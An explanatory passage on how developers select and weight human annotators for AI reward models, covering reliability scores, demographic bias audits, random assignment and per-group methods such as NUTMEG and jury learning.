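One comparison can involve several roles. For example, one of two answers about assisted dying may describe the law more accurately while the other treats the moral question more fairly. Coyne therefore recommends having annotators judge these qualities separately, with different annotators and methods for each. A developer could then use the algorithms to find lawyers to judge legal accuracy and a representative sample to judge fairness. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each quality should count, but points out that a single overall reward already weights them implicitly.

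### Who gets a low reliability score?

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system could ask some groups too rarely. Prices could have a similar effect if experts are expensive because they belong to privileged groups. The paper suggests limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions and auditing the β estimates for demographic bias. It doesn't test either remedy, and its annotators are simulated, so it provides no evidence of how large the problem is.

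The risk depends on how the developer measures reliability. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, annotators' backgrounds explained little of their consistency, so scores based on whether people repeat their own answers may not systematically exclude particular demographic groups.

Such scores can still favour one set of opinions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistency biases harm judgments downwards. The scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency would then favour the strictest annotators, whether or not they judge more carefully.

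Scores based on agreement carry a more direct risk. Ivey and colleagues cite research showing that conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so an agreement score would partly measure politics in a pool where most people are not conservative. One developer might call this bias, while another might say the score correctly identifies people who miss toxic language. They disagree about whether toxicity is a fact, a community's standard or a matter for the public to decide, and an audit that only compares average scores cannot settle that question.

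A more useful audit would compare groups on different kinds of question. In the example at the start of this section, both groups score 90% on factual questions, and both repeat their own answers 82% of the time on every kind of question. These figures show that the minority's overall score of 66% reflects different views rather than carelessness or ignorance. The developer has to plan for this audit in advance because it requires factual questions with known answers, repeated questions and information about annotators' backgrounds.

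Limiting how unevenly the system divides questions among annotators may lose little information. If one group has a β of 2, another has a β of 1, and the answers are close in quality, the first group's labels carry four times as much information. Guaranteeing the second group a fifth of the questions then reduces the total information by 15% compared with asking only the first group. If the second group's low β is an error in the estimate, the limit loses no information. However, the limit only guarantees that people are asked, and they will still have little influence if the developer weights their labels by β or reverses them.

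### Is it neutral not to select?

A developer who responds to these risks by assigning annotators at random is still choosing whose labels count, because each group's influence is then proportional to its share of the pool, and the developer set those shares by hiring. Even PRISM, which recruited participants in 75 countries, over-represents White, Western and English-speaking people. Coyne quotes Gordon and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that "we have to make a choice" because no classifier can make every user happy.

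The earlier example supports this reply. With random assignment, the minority provides 40% of the labels, but the reward model still scores the majority's answer higher on every contested question. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the penalty for drifting from it has strength 0.1, a reward gap of 0.32 makes the trained model give the majority's answer 96% of the time.

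But the reply doesn't show that selecting by reliability is just as good. Random assignment at least keeps the learned gap small enough for other qualities to outweigh it. If the minority's preferred answer is also more accurate, and accuracy is worth 1 point, that answer scores higher overall with random assignment's gap of 0.32 but lower with selection's gap of 2.20. Random assignment also leaves evidence of the disagreement in the labels, whereas a developer who has stopped asking the minority will see annotators who largely agree.

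### A separate model for each group

A developer can model each group separately instead of fitting one reward to everybody. NUTMEG, a method proposed by Ivey and colleagues, assumes that every item has one correct label per group, and that annotators give their own group's label when they are paying attention and otherwise answer by habit or at random. The algorithm estimates each group's labels and each person's attentiveness together, so it can identify a careless member of the minority without treating the whole minority as careless.

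NUTMEG produces labels rather than rewards, but the researchers also used its labels to train classifiers with a separate output for each group, and a developer could design a reward model the same way. On real data, these classifiers predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on pooled or unprocessed labels. The difference wasn't significant for offensiveness ratings, perhaps because people's views on offensiveness didn't follow the demographic groups in the data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree with one another, which doesn't require demographic information.

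NUTMEG's main drawback is that it needs many labels. In simulations with 10% random answers, it needed five labels per item to recover a minority's views with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool, and more than 15 when it made up 10%. With random assignment, even 15 labels leave about a fifth of items with no label from such a small group. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group labels enough items instead of just collecting more labels. Choosing annotators by group would do this with far fewer labels than random assignment, since a developer could get two labels from each of two groups with four labels per item.

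A reward model can generalise from one pair to others, so not every group has to judge every pair, but the model still learns less about small groups. If a group provides 10% of the labels and its reward is estimated from those alone, the standard errors are about three times as large as with the whole dataset. The personalised model in PRISM-X reduces this problem by representing each person as a mixture of a few shared profiles, so that labels from people with similar preferences improve one another's estimates.

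Separate rewards still don't determine what the chatbot should say when the groups want different things. Coyne describes two proposals for deciding this. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" predicts how each annotator would respond and lets the developer specify which groups decide, and in what proportions. Ramesh and colleagues' training method prioritises the groups the model currently serves worst. In both cases, the developer has to state openly whose preferences count and by how much.
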